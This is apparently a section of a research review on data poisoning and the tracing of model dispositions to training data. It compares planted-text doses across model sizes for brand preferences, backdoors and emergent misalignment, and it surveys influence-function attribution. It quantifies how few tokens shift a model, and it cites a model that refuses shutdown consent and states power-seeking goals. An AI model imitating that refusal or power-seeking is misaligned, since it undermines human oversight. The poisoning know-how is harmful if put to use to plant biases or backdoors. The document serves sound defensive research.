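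## Experiments repeated at several model sizes

Most controlled pretraining experiments use small models, so developers have to extrapolate the results to the large models they release. To do that, they need to know how the effect of a dose of planted text changes with model size. This is hard to measure because researchers usually train larger models on more text, so the same percentage of planted text amounts to more tokens.

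### Five sizes and three doses

The company-preference experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, varied both dose and model size, with every model pretrained from scratch. The models had 65 million, 150 million, 260 million, 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter.

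The researchers supplemented this text with short exchanges arguing that Citroën is better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, or Pfizer better than Moderna. Each model was trained on exchanges about only one pair of companies, and these made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of its training tokens. The exchanges contained no trigger, so if they worked, they should change the model's preference whenever the two companies are compared.

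The 40 handwritten exchanges for each pair of companies gave different reasons for the preference, such as safety, cost or comfort. The test compared the likelihoods of sentences favouring each company. A score of 50% means no preference, and the base models trained without the planted exchanges scored between 52% and 55%. Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same chat and safety examples, which contained no planted text, and repeated the test.

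| Model | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

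*Percentage points above an undosed model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs of companies.*

At the lowest share, the largest base model shifts almost four times as much as the smallest, but at the highest share all five base models shift by about 20 points. Larger models seem to be much more sensitive to small shares.

### Converting shares to counts

As the smallest and largest models already suggested, most of that apparent sensitivity disappears when the dose is a count of tokens:

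planted tokens = share × 40 × number of parameters

For the smallest model, a 0.01% share is 0.0001 × 40 × 65 million = 260,000 tokens. The next table pairs runs with similar token counts but shares that differ by a factor of ten.

| Planted tokens | Model | Share | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
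| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.84 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6 million | 150M | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |

These counts are a calculation from the published table, which gives only shares, and the figure of 40 tokens per parameter is approximate.

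In the base models, similar token counts mostly produced similar shifts. The smaller counts fit this pattern, with 26,000 tokens producing a shift of +3.0 points in the 65-million-parameter model and 104,000 producing +6.5 in the 260-million-parameter model. Above about 5 million tokens, the shifts leveled off near +20 points.

The worst match is the second pair, where 15% more tokens went with a shift almost 5 points larger. But share does worse. Any rule based on share alone has to predict the same shift for all five models at 0.01%. The measured shifts there run from 9.5 to 18.7, so the rule must miss at least one of them by 4.6 points or more. A simple formula based on the number of planted tokens, n, comes within about 2 points of all fifteen results:

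shift ≈ 20 × n / (n + 260,000)

This is the counting learner's formula with a ceiling of 20 points and m, the amount of competing text, set to 260,000. If m were the amount of web text comparing the two companies, it should have grown twentyfold between the smallest corpus and the largest. But the same constant fits every size, so something else probably limits the effect, such as the number of updates needed to change the network.

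The backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues likewise found a count that stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. They also found a threshold, but the brand preference shows no sign of one. The smallest model's preference shifted slightly after 26,000 tokens, far fewer than any of the backdoors needed. That is about 650 tokens for each of the 40 exchanges, or roughly ten repetitions of each.

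Averaging may hide sudden changes in individual answers. If brand comparisons each flipped suddenly but at different doses, their average would still rise smoothly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on false statements and found that beliefs about single facts flipped abruptly at every model size and dose. When all the added text was false, beliefs shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens.

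### Model size and corpus size rise together

The conversion doesn't prove that the count matters rather than the share, because in these runs the count is always the share multiplied by 40 times the model's size. The results would look the same if the share mattered and a model's sensitivity to it rose in proportion to its size. This is plausible, since the storage theory of Gu and colleagues predicts that larger models can learn proportionally rarer facts.

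Training the 65-million-parameter model on the largest model's 52 billion tokens, with 260,000 planted tokens among them, would separate the two explanations. Its preference should again shift by about 9.5 points if only the number of planted tokens matters, but by less than 3 points if their share of the corpus matters, because they would make up 0.0005% of it. The largest model took about nine hours to train on four H100 nodes, and this run would need about a twentieth of that computation.

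Hu and colleagues ran the opposite test with their agent backdoor, keeping the corpus fixed and changing only the model. Each model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted text. With one type of trigger, the attack succeeded after post-training on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. The amount and share of planted text were the same for all three models, so size clearly had its own effect on that behaviour.

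Differences in tokens per parameter can further complicate comparisons between model sizes, because sensitivity to planted text also changes during training. Halder and colleagues found this kind of change in sensitivity to general text quality. Graf and colleagues avoided the problem by training every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, but a commercial model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter is well outside the range they tested.

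### The opposite trend after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removed more of the preference from the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4%, and the largest kept 14%. At the smallest dose, the three smaller models kept 60% to 66%, and the two largest kept 14% and 21%.

The count no longer predicts the result either. In every pair in the second table, the smaller model ended with the larger shift, by 2.3 to 4.7 points. In the two largest models, raising the dose a hundredfold made no consistent difference. The remaining shift in those models was 1 to 3 points, so I would not read much into the order of the doses.

 

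One possible reason is that Graf and colleagues tested base models in the format of the planted text, but tested fine-tuned models in a chat format that the planted text had never used. The preference may depend more on the original format in larger models. The researchers also planted exchanges with "Q" and "A" labels and exchanges with no labels. In the largest model, the unlabelled text had no lasting effect after fine-tuning (−0.3 points), while the two labelled formats left shifts of just over 2 points. This fits the explanation, but in the smallest model the effect of the unlabelled text lasted best. Testing the fine-tuned models in the original format would show whether fine-tuning removed the preference or only kept it from appearing in the chat format.

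Larger models may also learn more from the same fine-tuning examples, and so change more. Either way, the result fits poorly with the theory of alignment elasticity, which predicts that behaviour learned from more pretraining data is harder to change.

This result is also the opposite of the backdoor results, where larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the contrast. Post-training has little chance to overwrite the response to a trigger it never contains, whereas ordinary chat may affect how a model answers any question about products. The agent experiment also used documents far more varied than 40 short exchanges. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that larger models generally forget more or less of what they learned in pretraining.

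### Brand preferences and values

A brand preference is unusually easy to change because models trained without the added documents were close to indifferent, and the web contains little competing text. There is much more competing text about values, and the amount grows with the corpus, so the number of documents needed to change values may not stay constant across model sizes.

Averaging over the three pairs may hide some evidence on this. The web probably contains more comparisons of Pfizer with Moderna than of Citroën with Renault, so competing text should make the vaccine preference harder to shift, especially in the larger corpora. A separate response curve for each pair would show whether it does.

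Values also have to carry over to new situations, and larger models seem to be better at that. In the shipping experiments of Baines and colleagues, the same 50 million tokens about the fair-allocation charter had almost no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model but a large effect on a 12-billion-parameter model. Following a charter means applying its rules to cases that the documents didn't cover, while a brand preference requires little more than associating a name with praise.

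Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, come closest to testing values in models trained from scratch at two sizes. They wrote a constitution and had another model write first-person comments from the constitution's point of view on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text. They trained one model of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and another of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. All the models then went through the same post-training, which used answers written in the same persona's voice.

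On moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, the comments reduced risky choices compared with ordinary pretraining by only about 2 percentage points in the smaller model, but by 18 in the larger one. Placing the comments throughout pretraining instead of only at the end reduced risky choices by about 4 points in the smaller model and 19 in the larger one. On difficult questions about the constitution, the advantage of placing them throughout was about 7 points in the smaller model and 14 in the larger one, but on the full set of constitution questions it was about the same in both.

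This suggests that experiments on small models can underestimate how far a value will generalise, but the comparison can't show what causes the difference. The larger model had nearly twice the parameters and was trained on five times as much text, which is almost three times as many tokens per parameter. If the comments made up the same share of both corpora, it was also trained on five times as many of them. The comparison covers only two model sizes, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold for one seed and training setup.

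Their post-training results may also help explain why the brand preferences faded. When they replaced the persona's answers with the original answers to the same prompts, the extra benefit of early comments on the dilemmas disappeared. The benefit depended on post-training that connected the assistant to the character the model had learned earlier, and the chat data in the brand experiment did not make that connection.

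### Emergent misalignment and model size

Fine-tuning experiments cover a much wider range of sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, using an alignment scale from 0 to 10. The difference tended to be greater in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 (a perfect straight line would be 1).

But the correlation depends heavily on the models with 200 billion parameters or more. The effect was about 3.7 points in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and 2.4 in GPT-4o. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, only one had an average effect above one point. The pattern looks more like a difference between two groups of models than a steady rise with size, and GPT-4o's place in the larger group depends on an outside estimate that it has 200 billion parameters.

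Models of the same size also differed widely. Llama-3.1-70B averaged about 1.5 points and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed twice the effect of its base version. Training history can therefore matter as much as a large change in size. The largest models also came from different developers than many of the small ones, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that model family could explain the correlation. They also acknowledge that few models showed a consistent effect. Several of the largest models use only part of their network for each token, so total parameter count may not be the right measure of size.

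The correlation with size was stronger for reckless medical advice, at 0.90, but the experiment used the same open models, so the problem of model family remains.

The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relation to size in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Its score runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. Comparing models of the same family avoids some of the confounding:

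| Model | Average shift towards misalignment |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.220 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.197 |

Tripling the size of Gemma 3 made no difference, and the larger Qwen3 model changed slightly less than the smaller one. The most affected of all eight models had 14 billion parameters, though it also lost almost 7 points of general ability, which may account for part of its score. These results make a steady increase with model size less likely, but they don't rule out an effect above 200 billion parameters, because the largest model tested had 70 billion. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed.

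Fine-tuning studies that varied both the amount of bad data and the model's size are no more consistent. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible on average after accounting for the poisoning rate and model family, but that larger Gemma 2 models were probably less susceptible.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) measured the toxicity of two small Llama models' responses to prompts in African American English. With 5% poisoned data, the toxicity score rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.3 to 35.1 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score rose about 6.5 points more, but this difference could easily be noise, because that model's score fell from 16.6 to 2.4 when the share of poisoned data increased from 0.33% to 1.31%.

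### The largest models tested

The largest models pretrained from scratch with a known dose are the 13-billion-parameter models in the backdoor experiments. Among those used to study a general disposition, the largest are the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues. Researchers have tested larger models only by training existing models on additional text.

| Training and disposition | Largest model | Doses tested at that size |
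|---|---|---|
| From scratch, backdoor (Souly and colleagues) | 13B | 100, 250 and 500 documents |
| From scratch, behaviour of AIs (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9B | About 1% of the corpus, or 500 million tokens late in training |
| From scratch, brand preference (Graf and colleagues) | 1.3B | 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Further pretraining, view of the Chinese government (Waight and colleagues) | 13B | Ten doses, up to 33 million tokens |
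| Midtraining, invented charter (Baines and colleagues) | 110B | 20 million, 190 million and 1 billion tokens |
| Midtraining, misbehaviour tied to an invented word (O'Brien and colleagues) | 550B | 300 million tokens |

Companies have used similar documents in commercial models whose sizes they don't publish. OpenAI tested one amount of this data in a model about the size of o4-mini, and Google DeepMind used Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic has applied its methods, including documents about Claude's constitution, to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. But Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they report having no systematic evidence of how the methods scale.

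The gap in training data is even wider. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as the largest backdoor models. If the number of tokens needed stays constant over that range, 260,000 tokens about an obscure brand would still produce half of the maximum shift in the base model. If the share of training data needed stays constant instead, at 0.01%, the same shift would take 1.5 billion tokens.

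## Tracing a disposition back to training documents

The experiments described so far vary the amount of one kind of training text and measure what the model does. Data attribution starts instead with something the model does and estimates how much each training document contributed to it.

This could improve how researchers measure a dose. Counting 10,000 documents treats them all as equally effective. With an influence score for each document, a researcher could add up the scores instead:

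weighted dose = sum of the documents' influence scores

Ten documents with a score of 0.1 would then be the same dose as a thousand documents with a score of 0.001. The weighted dose is worth computing only if documents differ a lot in influence and the scores are accurate.

### How an influence estimate works

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. Influence functions estimate the result with the same first-order calculus that predicts the effect of a small dose. The calculation has four steps:

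1. Choose a behaviour score f that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt.
2. Compute the gradient of f, which gives the change in f for a small change in each parameter.
3. Multiply the gradient by an approximate inverse of H, the curvature matrix from the small-dose formula.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training example, Lᵢ, and take its dot product with the result of step 3.

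In one line:

influence of example i on f = −∇fᵀ(H + λI)⁻¹∇Lᵢ

The damping constant λ keeps the inverse from growing without limit in flat directions. A positive result means another copy of the example would raise the score.

The third step is the hardest, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its part of H has a trillion entries. A method called K-FAC replaces that part with two matrices of a million entries each, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers. EK-FAC is a more accurate version of it. Researchers do this step only once per behaviour, so most of the remaining computation goes into finding a gradient for every training example.

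### Shutdown, paperclips and science fiction

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic first applied the method to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They examined four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

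A sequence with an influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the model's whole answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for the eight prompts that Grosse and colleagues plotted. Each answer therefore drew on many documents, but their contributions were very unequal. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the prompt. At the upper end, an average sequence in the top 1% had over 100 times the influence of an average sequence outside it. The researchers call this share a crude measure because it leaves out negative influence, and they suspect it understates the concentration.

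The highest scores roughly followed a power law. For a prompt about shutdown, the fitted distribution was so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite. A few documents may therefore account for much of the total weighted dose, and an estimate from a random sample that misses them could be far off.

In the shutdown prompt, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence came from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its human colleagues to leave. The second most influential described a man close to death in a desert. Most of the others were science fiction about lifelike AIs, often ones that wanted to survive. In two other prompts, the assistant plans to make paperclips without limit in one and says that its goal is to gain power in the other.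 The most influential sequences for those two prompts were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI.

This is some support for the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, since both stories and warnings about AIs contributed to the answers. It also shows a weakness of keyword filters like the one Tice and colleagues used, which would probably keep the desert passage because it doesn't mention AI.

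By contrast, the smallest model's top 20 sequences for the shutdown prompt shared short strings of words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the paperclip prompt, a top sequence was the word "paper" repeated. A larger model may therefore learn a disposition from documents that a smaller one can't connect to it. If so, in terms of the counting learner, both the supporting text, n, and the competing text, m, would include more kinds of document as models grow.

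Word order mattered too. "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" strongly influenced how the model completed that invented sentence, but a version that put the name first had much less influence. If dispositions work the same way, a story that describes an AI's situation and then its choice would have more effect than one that opens with the choice. However, full training might generalise across word orders in ways that a first-order estimate misses.

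The assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the influence calculations used pretrained models. The calculations can help explain why the assistant was able to give such an answer, but not why it gave that answer instead of another.

### Attribution in pretraining since 2023

Chang and colleagues later adapted a gradient method, TrackStar, to search 160 billion tokens of pretraining data for an 8-billion-parameter model, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025). Researchers working at this scale have mostly traced facts, which are easier to check than dispositions because they can tell whether a document states a fact.

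Even for facts, attribution methods often rank other documents above the ones the model learned the fact from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact and retrained, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. Then they checked whether three attribution methods found those sentences in the full dataset.

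For the grammatical pattern in sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the ranking methods reached at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and the method that ignored curvature was the weakest.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% when the researchers removed every sentence they found that mentioned both things, and for rarer names every sentence that mentioned either. Counting the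 documents that state a fact would therefore miss much of what the model learned it from. This is probably even more true of a disposition, because a story can support one without stating it.

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the closest study of a value, but it is much smaller. It examined 125 Wikipedia edits by volunteers who add information about animal welfare. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They estimated each passage's influence with MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the whole training run. They did five runs, each with a different training order. In every run, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers' edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, only four to six of the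 ten did, about as many as expected by chance.

The passages that most consistently ranked highest described specific, dated commitments, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Their ranking may have more to do with the test than with values, because the researchers measured how well the model predicted text. Many of the questions also asked about particular companies' policies, which such passages answer directly. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) instead tested how models reason about animal welfare, and found that moral judgements shifted the models more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios did. The same document can therefore affect one behaviour score much more than another.

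No comparable study has traced a broad character trait to the pretraining corpus. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not establish which pretraining text shapes persona vectors. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) suggests a way to find out. It traces internal circuits to training examples, then changes those examples to see whether the circuits form differently.

### From small models to large ones

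Attribution would take much less compute if researchers could calculate the scores in a small model and apply them to a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. Datasets that were better for a small model were generally better for the largest one too, even when the small model had 57 million parameters and was trained with 175 times less compute. The 40-million-parameter models were less reliable on two of the tests, both of which involved answering questions.

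On some tests, small models predicted the effect of a dataset well even though their own answers were no better than guesses. This is encouraging for research on dispositions, because even if a small model can't handle a forced-choice test, the likelihoods it assigns might show which text would shift a larger model.

These results compare whole datasets, and a dataset's average effect may carry over between models better than the effect of a single document. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to individual examples only in image classifiers. They retrained the largest classifier on random subsets of the data, predicted its loss from the summed attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. On ImageNet, even the large model's own scores predicted its losses weakly, with a correlation of about 0.21. Scores from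 models up to 1,000 times smaller did almost as well, with correlations of at least 0.19.

The Anthropic results are a reason for caution, because the top documents changed almost completely between models of 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Those models differed 64-fold in size, while the language models of Khaddaj and colleagues differed by at most 19-fold. Architecture also matters. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that scores from a model of another size remained useful if its architecture was similar, but could become much worse if it was not.

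### Equal counts are not equal doses

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested how much documents of the same kind differ in influence. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which produced emergent misalignment. To compute the behaviour score, they sampled the misaligned model's answers to 44 general questions and weighted each answer by how much better or worse it was than the model's average answer to that question. They ranked the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each kind of removal.

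| Examples removed (1,180 of 5,900) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Removing the same number of bad examples made the model better, worse or no different, depending on which ones were removed. The choice of examples mattered even more in small training sets. Training on one selection of 5% of the examples, about 295, produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while another selection of the same size produced them 20% of the time.

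Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, divided it into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Misalignment generally rose with influence across the groups, so the differences weren't limited to a few extreme examples. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher after training on the most influential tenth than on a random tenth, and about 20 points lower after training on the least influential tenth. Part of the difference arose because the model learned less from the low-ranked examples. After training on only the least influential fifth, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full set.

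How harmful an example looks is a poor guide to its influence. Removing the fifth of examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two nearly perfectly and more accurately than the influence scores did, yet filtering by influence changed misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but neither trait explained most of the difference, and Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation for it.

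Influence also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from models in the same family weren't clearly more similar. Removing examples from OLMo's training data generally had less effect when they were chosen using another model's scores instead of OLMo's own.

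These examples all gave bad advice on a single subject in the same format, and pretraining documents vary far more. Two studies could use the same number of documents about dishonest AIs and get different results because their documents differed in influence. A response curve from randomly chosen documents describes only the average document, so a developer who filters out the most blatant cases first could see a much larger or smaller effect than the curve predicts.

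### Scoring examples against a persona vector

Influence scores for one particular answer can reward the wrong kind of similarity. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the example of an answer about violent revenge that also mentions identity checks and speech laws. Standard influence functions traced it to training text on legal terms, tax relief and food. The researchers instead measured influence on the model's activation along a persona vector, v, in this case one for "evil":

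behaviour score = v · (the model's activations on the test input)

The other three steps stay the same. For the revenge answer, the new method picked out training text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers tested Concept Influence on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four datasets that were half harmless and half bad, with the bad half containing extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and had a judge score its answers for evil from 0 to 100. Concept Influence separated the examples better than standard influence functions on all four datasets. With insecure code, the model scored about 1 after training on the full mixture and about ten times as high after training on a small subset chosen by influence. A developer who tested only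 the full mixture could easily have concluded that the data was harmless.

The method takes as long as standard influence functions, but two simpler methods are much faster:

| Method | What it compares with the persona vector | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | The example's full training effect, adjusted for curvature | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations on the example's answer minus those on the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
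| Vector filter | Activations on the example alone | 57 seconds |

*Standard influence functions took 1,161 seconds. Calculating the inverse curvature takes extra time.*

At those speeds, scoring as many documents as OpenAI used in its midtraining experiment (230,000) would take about three days with Concept Influence and under four hours with the vector filter. Documents longer than the test examples would take more time. The fast methods also don't require fine-tuning the model first, so a developer can use them to screen data before training.

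These methods work best when the training data resembles the test. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which don't look evil but can still make a model misbehave. It did better on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by humans. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is a good result, but all three evil scores are very low on a 100-point scale.

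### How far to trust the rankings

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity according to a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. Document rankings from different families agreed poorly, which suggests that the families measure different things. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

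Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Only methods in the same family consistently reached 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can agree on such pairs even when their full rankings correlate poorly. But they fitted a separate predictor for each test example, and each predictor could reverse the first method's order, so high accuracy does not necessarily mean that the methods agree. Plain gradient methods and one that adjusts for curvature had high accuracy on pairs but an average correlation near zero. This could happen if they ranked documents in the same order for some test examples and in the opposite order for others.

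Comparing attribution methods with each other can't show which is right, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that benchmarks conflict even on whether gradient methods beat keyword search. Retraining is a better test. It confirmed the attributions in the experiments on bad advice, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effect of removing examples or giving them more weight. Retraining is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining, where twelve runs of the size used by Tice and colleagues would take about 240,000 H100 hours for each group of documents removed.

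### Documents that act together

Adding up documents' scores assumes that each document has the same effect whatever else is in the training data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this assumption comes from the first-order approximation and does not hold in real retraining.

The counting learner shows how the error grows. Suppose 100 documents support answer A and 900 oppose it, so the learner gives A 10% of the time. The first-order influence of one more supporting document is 900 ÷ 1,000², or 0.09 percentage points.

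| Supporting documents added | Rate predicted by adding influence | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 19% | 18.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 52.6% |
| 2,000 | 190% | 70% |

The prediction is accurate for a small change but impossible for a large one. Thresholds cause the opposite problem. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the corpus contains 1,000 such documents, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each would have an influence near zero, even though removing all of them would prevent the backdoor.

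The bad-advice experiment also contradicts the assumption that the effects of training examples add up. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 5% of OLMo's answers were misaligned, so the full dataset added at least 40 percentage points. If effects added up, removing a random fifth of the examples would lower the misalignment rate by about 8 points, but it barely changed. Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate by almost 10 points, which would mean that those examples made the model safer, but training on them alone still made it misaligned. In the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues, the bad examples and the clean ones had an effect only when combined, which can't be reproduced by adding up a fixed score for each example.

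A document's influence also changes as the model learns. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the documents that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing groups of the same size than for predicting the effect of a much larger or smaller dose. Researchers could test the weighted dose by training one model on 1,000 documents with high influence scores and another on 2,000 documents whose scores add up to the same total. If the weighted dose is a better measure than the number of documents, the two models should behave alike, while a third model trained on 1,000 documents with low scores should shift less.

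## Comparing existing models with their training corpora

Influence scores take a lot of computation and full access to a model. A less demanding method works on models that others have already trained. Researchers measure which way an open corpus and the model trained on it lean on some question, then correlate the two measurements.

Researchers using this design don't control how much of a given text a model is trained on, so they need a further argument to show that the text shaped the model. Both may instead reflect something else, such as the developer's preferences, which affect both filtering and fine-tuning. The cross-country audits by Waight and colleagues have the same weakness. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A model that expresses every stance half as strongly as its corpus can have the same correlation as one that expresses every stance twice as strongly,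 so even if the relationship is causal, the correlation doesn't show how much a model's dispositions change when the data changes.

### Political text in three open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three model families whose pretraining corpora are public and don't overlap: OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon 2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion). They sampled about 175,000 to 474,000 English documents from each pretraining or midtraining corpus, leaving out code and mathematics, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

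On average, 5.4% of these documents took a political side, compared with 2.5% in OLMo 3's post-training data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining and midtraining corpora and reached 6.29 in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning examples.

The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because on a test set of news articles the labelling models identified 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. A second check, based on which news outlets the documents came from, adds little evidence. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched documents, but they also made up 79% of the outlets on the list.

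For a finer measure, Ceron and colleagues had another model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. A corpus's stance on a policy is

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the sample from The Pile, Pythia's corpus, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, which gives a stance of +0.37.

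These counts are useful for dose experiments because they show roughly how much competing text there is. In the same sample, 459 documents supported restricting migration and 533 opposed it, together about 0.6% of the total. A learner that matched these proportions would favour restrictions 46% of the time. Raising that to 56% would take another 228 supporting documents, or 0.13% of the sample. In a corpus of 22 trillion tokens with the same mix, that share would be about 29 billion tokens, far more than anyone has needed to instil a backdoor or a brand preference.

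### Eight policies, three families

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers per version. Then they correlated each model's eight stances with those of its training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Pretraining | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
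| OLMo 3 base | Midtraining | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, preference optimisation | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 base | Pretraining | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia base | Pretraining | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

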